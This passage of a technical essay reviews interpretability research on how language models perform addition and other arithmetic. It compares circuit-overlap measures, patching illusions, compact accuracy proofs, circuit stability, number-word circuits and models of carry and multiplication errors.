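Suppose a model has 700 heads and MLPs, and every circuit contains 70 of them. The circuits for addition in equations and in stories share 53. The figures are invented, except that the middle row matches the average overlap of 0.56 that Li and Subramani found between different tasks:

| Circuits compared | Shared units | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets | 7 | 7/133 = 0.05 |
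| Equations and science questions | 50 | 50/90 = 0.56 |
| Equations and stories | 53 | 53/87 = 0.61 |

Equations and stories share only three more units with each other than with science questions, so their overlap of 0.61 is less conclusive than it seems when compared with random sets. Those three units might only respond to digits, so a better baseline is a task that involves numbers but no calculation, such as Stolfo and colleagues' question about how many pens Paul has.

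Sometimes a high overlap is unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B Instruct has 26 MLPs, and its circuits typically had 22 or 23 units, nearly all of them MLPs. Two sets of 22 MLPs out of 26 must share at least 18, so their overlap is at least 18/26, or 0.69.

The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani repeated their search with *relevance patching*, which estimates each unit's effect with a modified gradient. For the same task, the two methods found circuits with an average overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between different tasks under the original method. Comparing an equation circuit from one paper with a story circuit from another therefore makes little sense.

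### How the prompts shape the circuit

The choice of prompts also affects which circuit a search returns. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Daking Rai, Mor Geva and Ziyu Yao examined circuits found on mixed sets of prompts. One set combined addition with *entity binding*, in which a model reads something like "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to name what is in box D. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored -0.17 on binding and the binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so neither was useful for the other task. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding.

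The mixed circuit's edges suggest that the search mostly combined two mechanisms rather than finding one that both tasks share. Only 28% of the edges appeared in both single-task circuits, while 15% came from the addition circuit alone, 55% from the binding circuit alone, and 2% from neither. The circuit's high scores did not reveal this. A mixed circuit doesn't always score well on both tasks; with ordinary attribution patching, for example, it scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on binding.

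A word problem is a mixture of this kind. To solve the one about Mia's apples, a model has to connect the 5 with Mia and then add. A circuit found on such problems may contain both a binding mechanism and an addition mechanism. The circuit found on equations would then fail on stories because it lacks the binding mechanism, even if the model adds the same way in both.

Rai, Geva and Yao also varied the prompts within a task and tested whether the circuit found on one version worked on another. Out of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Small changes to the prompts could stop a circuit from working. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found with questions about the first of eight objects scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93. If the stories in a dataset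 always give the relevant numbers in the same place, a circuit found on them may work only for stories built that way.

For addition, they compared "10 + 50 =" with questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Circuit found on | Score on symbols | Score on the worded question |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| The worded question | 0.90 | 0.97 |

By this test, the model uses one circuit for both formats. The scores are also well above those of circuits for unrelated tasks, which scored 0.12 (binding), 0.15 (the two-name task) and 0.55 (completing repeated sequences) on symbolic addition.

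The two formats have separate circuits by other tests. The overlap between the circuits is only 0.35, compared with 0.58 for circuits found on two halves of the same prompts and 0.03 for random sets of edges. When Rai, Geva and Yao used an algorithm to group the prompts by which edges mattered, it separated the two formats perfectly. But it also perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, although the circuits for those were interchangeable. The grouping may therefore reflect the layout of the prompt more than the way the model adds.

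The most natural reading is that the model processes the numbers through partly different routes that lead to a common calculation. But the evidence for a common calculation is limited because these circuits treat each MLP as a single unit. They also contain 5% of about a million edges, enough that they could include more than one route. The worded questions name the operation, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a story.

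### Overlap and function can come apart

The two addition circuits work on each other's prompts even though their overlap is 0.35. In the same model, Rai, Geva and Yao found circuits for two versions of the two-name task, one with ordinary names and one with labels such as "Person X". These circuits overlapped slightly more, at 0.38, but each did worse on the other version's prompts than the circuit found on those prompts. The scores were 0.78 against 0.92 in one direction and 0.79 against 0.90 in the other.

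Hanna and colleagues warned in 2024 that two circuits can share many components without each working on the other's task. Their circuits for categories and capitals had an overlap of 0.58, but only one worked well on the other's task. Two versions of the greater-than task, one with prices and one with lists of years, had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each circuit worked well on the other's prompts. Across all their pairs of tasks, overlap and cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but much of that comes from circuits with almost nothing in common, which fail on each other's tasks, and identical circuits, which can't fail. Moderate overlap, which is usual between circuits for equations and stories, predicts little about whether they will work on each other's tasks.

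Part of the explanation is that overlap counts every edge equally, even though the edge from the input to the first MLP is often indispensable. On the task of choosing between "is" and "are", ordinary attribution patching ranked this edge too low, and the circuits it found did not work at all until they had 1,000 edges. Two circuits that differ only in this edge could have an overlap close to 1, yet only one would work.

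The opposite can happen if a model has redundant parts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives conditions under which two circuits with low overlap both preserve a model's accuracy. Suppose the correct answer's logit leads all others by at least $\gamma$, and the two circuits' contributions to any logit differ by at most $\delta$. Switching circuits can lower the correct logit by $\delta$ and raise a rival by $\delta$, so the answer stays the same as long as

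$$\delta < \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

With a lead of 2 and a difference of 0.8, for example, the correct answer still leads by at least 0.4.

The theorem assumes that two such sets of edges exist and that the logits respond roughly linearly, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real models. If it does happen, a search could return one set for equations and the other for stories, even though the model uses both sets in both formats. Low overlap would then be misleading evidence against reuse.

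### Directions that work only when patched

Testing what a component does, instead of counting it, avoids these problems but can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a few directions of an activation can change the model's answer as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use those directions that way.

A two-number activation shows how. Suppose the first entry records the amount to add, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do respond to the second entry, but it is 0 in every ordinary run. The original run has the activation (0, 0) and the other run has (10, 0). Now patch along the direction (0.6, 0.8), as in the method that Feucht and colleagues used for calendar questions. The two runs have the values 0 and 6 along this direction, so the patch adds

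$$6 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (3.6,\ 4.8)$$

The second entry is now 4.8. The patch has transferred information from an entry that later layers ignore to one that is normally inactive, so the answer may change even though the model does not normally read the amount from this direction. Makelov and colleagues call this a *dormant parallel pathway*.

Two checks expose the illusion in this example. Copying the whole activation gives (10, 0), which has no effect on the answer. Patching along the direction alone gives the second entry a value that never occurs in ordinary runs. A search that trains its directions only to produce the predicted answers, as distributed alignment search does, could easily settle on such a direction.

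Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection seems fair to me. A model can spread one quantity over many entries, and almost any direction that captures it will include something that later layers don't use, so an unused part alone can't disqualify an explanation.

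Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching either, so the two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. They argue that a successful patch needs further evidence. Feucht and colleagues have some for their calendar results. Setting 28 neurons to zero made the model worse at calendar questions, which a dormant pathway would not explain.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even if every patch works for the right reason, more than one explanation may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. The networks learned Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output.

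A network could use either of two procedures to check whether exactly one of two inputs is true. It could check that at least one input is true and then exclude the case where both are. It could also check for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either. Both procedures give the same output for all four possible input combinations, but their intermediate steps differ, so one might hope to tell them apart by patching those steps.

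Méloux and colleagues found that a network's behaviour often has more than one explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests on the same network, and the same algorithm could match different subspaces of it.

It's unclear how far this carries over to language models. A model that adds numbers up to 999 allows far more experiments than a function with two true-or-false inputs, and each experiment could rule out a rival explanation. But a language model also has far more places to look for a match, so an accidental one is easier to find. In practice, researchers usually test one explanation and perhaps a few alternatives. For example, the tests of the helix formula in GPT-J show that it does better than the alternatives Kantamneni and Tegmark tried, but some other formula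 might do as well.

### What each kind of evidence rules out

The table ranks five kinds of evidence that a model reuses its addition mechanism in stories, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it rules out | Rival that survives | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations and stories share parts | Entirely separate parts | General-purpose parts | Measure overlap with tasks that involve numbers but no sum |
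| Removing the equation parts damages stories | Parts that are idle in stories | Parts that read or write any number | Remove them while the model only retrieves a number |
| Activations transfer between the formats | Incompatible representations | The activation already contains the answer, or the patch opens a dormant pathway | Copy one operand, so that the new answer belongs to neither problem, and check that patched values are normal |
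| A new intervention has the predicted effect | Shared parts with unrelated roles | A mechanism that works in stories only when forced | Remove it from an unaltered story |
| The parts compute the same function in both formats | Shared parts that do different calculations | Different steps with the same results | Try numbers outside the tested range and patch the intermediate steps |

Removing parts of a model is informative only if the researcher selects those parts using equations alone, which Naganna and colleagues did not do. A removal that doesn't hurt performance is also weaker evidence than one that does, because other parts may take over, as in Quirke and colleagues' networks.

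A predicted intervention ranks above a transfer because it requires a claim about what the parts do. Such an intervention may still not show whether the model uses the mechanism without being altered, as Merullo and colleagues' did not, so the table also requires removing the mechanism while the model solves an unaltered story. Competing explanations should also predict different results. For example, suppose we change the neurons for the last digit so that an equation gives 573 instead of 578. If the same change turns a story's answer from 46 into 43, that supports a shared circuit for last digits, because a neuron that simply promotes the number 573 would not have this effect.

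To get the last kind of evidence, researchers would record the inputs and outputs of the shared parts for every pair of numbers in both formats. Exoo and colleagues came close to this in their small network. In a large model, this would take much more work than counting shared neurons. Researchers would also still need to remove the parts and see whether the answer changes, because a part can compute the right sum in a word problem without affecting the answer.

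Even if the functions match on every pair of numbers tested, it may remain unclear whether the parts follow the same steps, as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms. This matters for longer numbers, where two procedures that agree up to 999 can give different results.

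## Predicting a model's answers from its arithmetic mechanism, 2024 to 2026

According to the 2021 proposal, knowing how a model adds should also make its answers easier to predict. Researchers might try to predict whether the model gets a problem right, which wrong answer it gives, or how it behaves on inputs unlike those they have tested. They may succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Even a correct account of the addition may not be enough, since Llama-3.1-8B often had the correct sum internally when it answered a calendar question wrong.

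### Proving a minimum accuracy

The most reliable prediction would be a proof that a model answers at least a certain share of problems correctly. For a small network, we can prove this by running it on every possible input, without knowing its mechanism. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network's mechanism makes a shorter proof possible.

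They trained 151 networks, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up, so a number that is 10 below the largest gets less than 1/200,000 as much attention. A proof can use this fact. Suppose the largest number is 50. Instead of checking every small number that could appear beside it, the proof checks only the most harmful effect that any of them could have. If 50 still wins, that one check covers all of these inputs. If it doesn't, the proof has to count them all as errors, even though the network may get most of them right. Shorter proofs therefore guarantee less:

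| Method | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also check small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of the errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Among proofs of the same type, networks that fit the explanation more closely tended to have higher guarantees. The guarantee therefore also measures how good the explanation is.

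The main obstacle to doing this for larger models is that small errors the explanation doesn't cover add up. Suppose 100 parts of a model each raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.1, in a way nobody understands. If these effects are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. But a proof has to allow for all 100 lowering the lead, by a total of 10. If the right answer leads by 4, the model will almost always be right, but the proof can't establish this. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a one-layer model. When they separately approximated the matrices that together determine attention, the guarantee became worthless.

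Their networks also had no MLPs, where most of the arithmetic in language models seems to happen. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied the MLP in networks that add modulo 59 with the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had already found that this MLP doubles an angle, but they had checked it by running the MLP on every input. Yip and colleagues explain how the neurons do it. For a circle with frequency $w$, the neurons together approximate the integral

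$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. For a neuron with offset $\phi$, the first factor is how strongly the neuron fires, and the second is how much it then raises the logit of answer $c$. Each neuron adds one narrow rectangle to the area under the curve, and the total area is largest for the correct answer.

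The widths of the rectangles limit how far their sum can be from the true area, which gives a bound on the error without running the network on every input. For the four circles in the main network, the bounds were 48% to 70% of the average size of the integral, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% means the explanation captures something real, but these bounds apply to the MLP's output and don't guarantee any particular accuracy.

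The analysis also corrects an earlier prediction. According to the Pizza formula, a circle gives almost no information when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of it. But most neurons also respond to a weaker wave with twice the frequency, which adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This term helps most where the Pizza formula is weakest. In the earlier example, 77 + 73 on circle 14, the Pizza factor is 0.014, but $-\cos(w(a-b))$ is almost 1. As a result, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. Someone who knew that the network used Pizza but didn't know about the weaker waves would have predicted much lower confidence on some sums than the network showed.

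Researchers have also proved accuracy guarantees for networks that learn *group operations*, a family that includes modular addition. The proofs in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compare the real network with an idealised one that follows the explanation being tested. If the right answer's lead in the idealised network is greater than the largest possible difference between the two networks' logits, the real network must be right too. This gave informative guarantees for most of the trained networks. In one example, the proof based on the new explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while the proof based on an older one guaranteed 0%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to assess explanations found by other methods.

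Such a proof would add little for sums of two numbers below 1,000, since a million test runs would cover every case. It would be more valuable for word problems, which nobody can list in full. But a proof requires an exact definition of the inputs it covers, and "every short story that calls for addition" has none. Researchers could define a set of templates with interchangeable names, objects and numbers, but the guarantee would apply only to those templates.

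### Circuits that change with the length of the numbers

For pretrained models, researchers have mostly looked for statistical predictions instead. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, starts from the idea that a model with one general method of adding should use the same circuit for short and long numbers. If it learned a separate method for each length, it would have no method for sufficiently long numbers.

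Sun gives every edge $e$ a score $c(e)$, the average change in performance when that edge is ablated. The scores for two subtasks $s$ and $s'$ can then be compared by their rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 if both subtasks put the edges in the same order of importance. *Circuit stability* is the average over pairs of subtasks:

$$\text{stability} = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\right]$$

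If there are several reasonable ways to divide a task into subtasks, the lowest average counts.

Sun tested this on Gemma-2-2B with sums of two numbers that each had between one and eight digits. Every combination of lengths was a subtask, 64 in all. With a required correlation of 0.6, the subtasks fell into roughly five groups. For example, sums with a much longer first number were in a different group from sums with a much longer second number. Sun took this as a sign that Gemma doesn't treat $a+b$ and $b+a$ alike, and expected its accuracy to depend on the order. The table shows some of the results:

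| Digits in the two numbers | Accuracy, longer number first | Accuracy, shorter number first | Same group of circuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 70% | 47% | No |
| 6 and 3 | 63% | 41% | No |
| 8 and 1 | 69% | 71% | No |
| 5 and 4 | 69% | 69% | Yes |
| 6 and 5 | 60% | 44% | Yes |

The order often mattered, as Sun expected. But the third row shows different circuits with nearly equal accuracy, and the last row shows similar circuits whose accuracy differs by 16 points. The groups give some indication of where accuracy changes, but they don't reliably predict the change for a particular pair of lengths.

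Sums of two equally long numbers formed a separate group, and for these sums the circuits were more informative than the length of the problem. Gemma got 22% of sums right when both numbers had eight digits, but only 6% when the second had seven, the opposite of what we would expect if fewer digits made a sum easier. Perhaps Gemma, which reads numbers one digit at a time, matches up the columns more easily when both numbers have the same length.

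All of this evidence is correlational. Sun suggests that unstable circuits may cause failures, but a circuit could also look unstable because the model is failing. If Gemma gets only 7% of some sums right, the scores for its edges may largely reflect whatever it does instead of adding.

### From digits to number words

De Varda and colleagues predicted success on individual problems. They tested 13 pretrained models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 additions and subtractions of two or three numbers. Each problem appeared in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words, as in "forty-four plus twenty-two equals".

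De Varda and colleagues searched for the units that favour the model's own answer, right or wrong. The models got most of the worded problems wrong, so searching for units that favour the correct answer would describe a mechanism the model hardly uses. Suppose a model answers 66 to "44 + 22 =" and 22 to "44 - 22 =". They used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP unit at the last position shifts the model's preference from 22 to 66. If the model wrongly answered 56 to the worded addition, they measured the shift towards 56 instead. For each model, the 1% of units with the highest scores on problems in digits make up its *numeric circuit*.

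They then compared this circuit with the top 1% for each kind of number word:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Across 13 models, those whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeric circuit were usually better at English number words. The correlation was 0.75, so overlap accounts for 56% of the variance in accuracy, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.92. Some other factor, such as more training, might also raise both overlap and accuracy in more capable models.

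For individual problems, de Varda and colleagues measured the *loading* on the numeric circuit $S$, which is the sum of its units' scores on that problem:

$$\text{loading}(x) = \sum_{i \in S} \text{score}_i(x)$$

They scaled the scores so that a loading of 0.6 means that these units account for an estimated 60% of the model's shift from one answer to the other. Loading was significantly higher on correctly solved problems in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. The median correlations between loading and success were modest, at 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29 respectively. Even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variance.

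The models almost always failed when the numeric circuit was hardly engaged. They were more likely to succeed when it was strongly engaged, but still often failed. We would expect this if the circuit is necessary but not sufficient. For instance, a model may misread "forty-four" and then add correctly, or make a mistake when it writes the result.

Failure is also easier to predict when most answers are wrong. Median accuracy in Italian was 6.8%, so always predicting failure would be right about 93% of the time for a typical model. English is a better test because the typical model solved more than a third of the problems, and even there accuracy was close to zero at low loading.

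To check that these results didn't depend on the approximation in attribution patching, de Varda and colleagues also patched the activations directly. They copied the numeric circuit's activations from the original problem into the version with plus and minus swapped, and measured how much of the model's original preference returned. More of it returned for problems the model had solved. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, significant in 32, and much larger than for random units.

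The numeric circuit therefore affects the answers, and its effect is larger when the model is right. But the experiment doesn't establish that engaging the circuit more would turn wrong answers into right ones. Testing that would require strengthening the circuit on problems the model gets wrong, without supplying the answer.

### Probes and confidence

Looking inside a model is worthwhile for prediction only if it adds something to simpler methods. De Varda and colleagues compared loading with four alternatives in Llama-3.1-8B. Two were probes trained on 2,000 other problems in digits to predict whether the model would be right. The other two, the average log probability of the model's answer and the *entropy* of its next-token prediction, measured the model's confidence. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens instead of strongly favouring one.

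Loading did at least as well as both probes in all three languages, although it requires no labelled examples. But entropy, which doesn't require labels either, predicted success as well or better:

| Format | Variance in success attributed to loading | Variance attributed to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading still improved the prediction in every language when all the other measures were included, so it contains information that confidence doesn't. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer would probably start with entropy, which takes one run and no analysis of the model's internals. Loading is more useful for explaining a failure, because a confident wrong answer with low loading suggests that the model didn't use its usual arithmetic units.

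The digit circuit worked well in the main experiment largely because the models solved most of the problems in digits. When de Varda and colleagues chose problems so that Llama solved 80% in every format, the circuit found on any one format predicted success in every other, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. A circuit found on 400 digit problems that Llama got wrong barely predicted success, with correlations between -0.05 and 0.11.

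If all formats partly rely on the same arithmetic units, that would explain why circuits from different formats predict one another. But the loading measures only how strongly those units affect the answer, not what they compute. The problems also state the operation with "plus" or its translation, so the results may not apply to stories where the model has to choose the operation.

According to *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that a model's arithmetic accuracy can be predicted from how closely its representation of the output follows the expected waves.

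### Predicting carry errors

Some accounts of addition also predict which sums a model will get wrong. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models that write sums one digit at a time, starting from the left, look only one column ahead for a carry. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so they must carry into the hundreds. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, which such a model ignores when writing the first digit. It would have to guess between 3 and 4.

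From this rule, they predicted that 97.4% of first digits would be right. The measured accuracies, with and without a solved example in the prompt, were between 97.1% and 98.0% for Gemma-7B and between 94.6% and 97.5% for Mistral-7B. The prediction is close to these figures, but it treats all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up 10% of the time. If the model gets half of these cases wrong, the predicted accuracy is 95%, and three of the four measured accuracies are clearly higher. The models may therefore use some information from the units digits.

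The models' errors are better evidence. Baeumel and colleagues made five sets of 100 sums with different kinds of carries. Both models had trouble with the first digit only in the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9, whether or not the units produced a carry. The rule also explains why adding more numbers is harder. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so 9 of the 37 possible sums of its digits leave its own carry uncertain.

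Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, replace the strict limit of one column with noise. They studied Qwen3-4B on sums of three ten-digit numbers. Their model of its errors uses a *carry potential*, which combines all the columns to the right of the current digit and gives each one a tenth of the weight of the column before it. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, the potential is

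$$\Phi = \frac{14}{10} + \frac{11}{100} = 1.51$$

Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. Wen and colleagues suggest that Qwen estimates this potential with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. If $\delta$ is the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the error, then

$$P(\text{wrong carry}) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

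where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed error is more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. The best fit was $\sigma = 0.05$, which gives these predictions:

| Carry potential | Correct carry | Predicted error rate | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1 | 34% | Digit too low by 1 |
| 1.10 | 1 | 2% | Digit too low by 1 |
| 1.50 | 1 | Almost 0% | None |
| 1.95 | 1 | 16% | Digit too high by 1 |

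The formula explained 80% of the variation in Qwen's rate of off-by-one errors. Its one adjustable number, $\sigma$, was chosen to fit those same errors, so this isn't a test on new data. Still, a formula with only one adjustable number could easily have failed to fit the pattern.

This may also explain why models seem to look only one column ahead. Raising the sum of the next column by 1 changes the potential by 0.1, twice the typical error. The same increase in the column after that changes it by only 0.01, well below the typical error. The two teams studied different models, so this link is a guess.

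To find out where the errors come from, Wen and colleagues trained probes to read the current column's sum and the carry potential from Qwen's final layer, then calculated the digit from both. This gave the correct digit 86.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 90.5% when they replaced the probe's column sum with the true one, and to 96.0% when they replaced its carry with the true one, so the carry appears to be less reliable than the column sum. They also pushed activations toward a higher or lower carry, which changed Qwen's digit. As predicted, a smaller push was enough when the potential was already close to a threshold.

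### Multiplication errors follow other patterns

Long multiplication includes additions and carries, so the same account might predict its errors. Bolton and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with five small models and 16,991 multiplications. For two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the formula fitted worse than a constant error rate ($R^2 = -1.74$). Carries are also much larger in multiplication. The potential reaches 17 in 99 × 99, but stays below 3 when three numbers are added.

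The errors did have a pattern, but a different one. When Qwen3.5-2B wrote a wrong tens digit, the digit was usually even if the correct one was even and odd if the correct one was odd. Four of the nine possible wrong digits meet this condition, so chance would produce it about 44% of the time:

| Model, from most to least accurate | Wrong tens digits that were correctly even or odd | Multiplications correct |
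|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

Qwen3.5-2B also tended to get the rough size right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of its wrong digits were off by one.

These errors would make sense if the model computes rough size and remainders separately, as GPT-2-XL does in addition, and is better at telling even from odd than at finding the exact digit. But Bolton and colleagues examined only the answers, so nobody has checked whether this happens inside the model. The idea also doesn't explain why the models differ. Llama-3.1-8B has separate neurons for odd and even sums, yet when the smaller Llama model in this test multiplied incorrectly, its answers matched the correct ones in being odd or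 even no more often than chance. That model may have been too inaccurate for a pattern to appear, but accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen model was the most accurate of the five and had a much weaker pattern than Qwen3.5-2B.

### Inputs unlike the tested ones

A mechanism would be most useful for predicting a model's answers on inputs where test results are no longer a good guide. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on five tasks. None involved addition, but in one the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. They found the mechanism on familiar prompts, then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. These changes lowered the model's accuracy, and they tried to predict from the mechanism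 which answers would be wrong.

Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses problems the model has already solved. They first use distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used for calendar questions, to locate an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They then copy this result from the new problem into the model's runs on several solved problems. If those runs now produce the answer the model gave to the new problem, the method predicts that this answer is correct. Otherwise, the model probably reached its answer in some other way, and the method predicts an error.

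Methods were scored by the probability that they rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar prompts, methods based on the mechanism did about as well as the model's confidence or slightly better. On changed prompts, counterfactual simulation did 13.84% better than earlier methods on average. These results are more encouraging than the comparison with entropy for number words, perhaps because counterfactual simulation tests a particular step in the calculation and not just how much certain units contribute. The tasks and models also differed, so the two methods need a direct comparison on arithmetic.

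Applied to word problems, counterfactual simulation could detect an answer that the model didn't calculate. If a model answered 8 to the story about Mia's apples because 8 is common in such stories, copying its supposed sum into solved equations should not make them produce 8. But if the model added 5 and 3 instead of subtracting in the story about Tom's apples, the copied sum would make the equations produce 8, matching the model's answer, and the method would predict that this wrong answer is correct.
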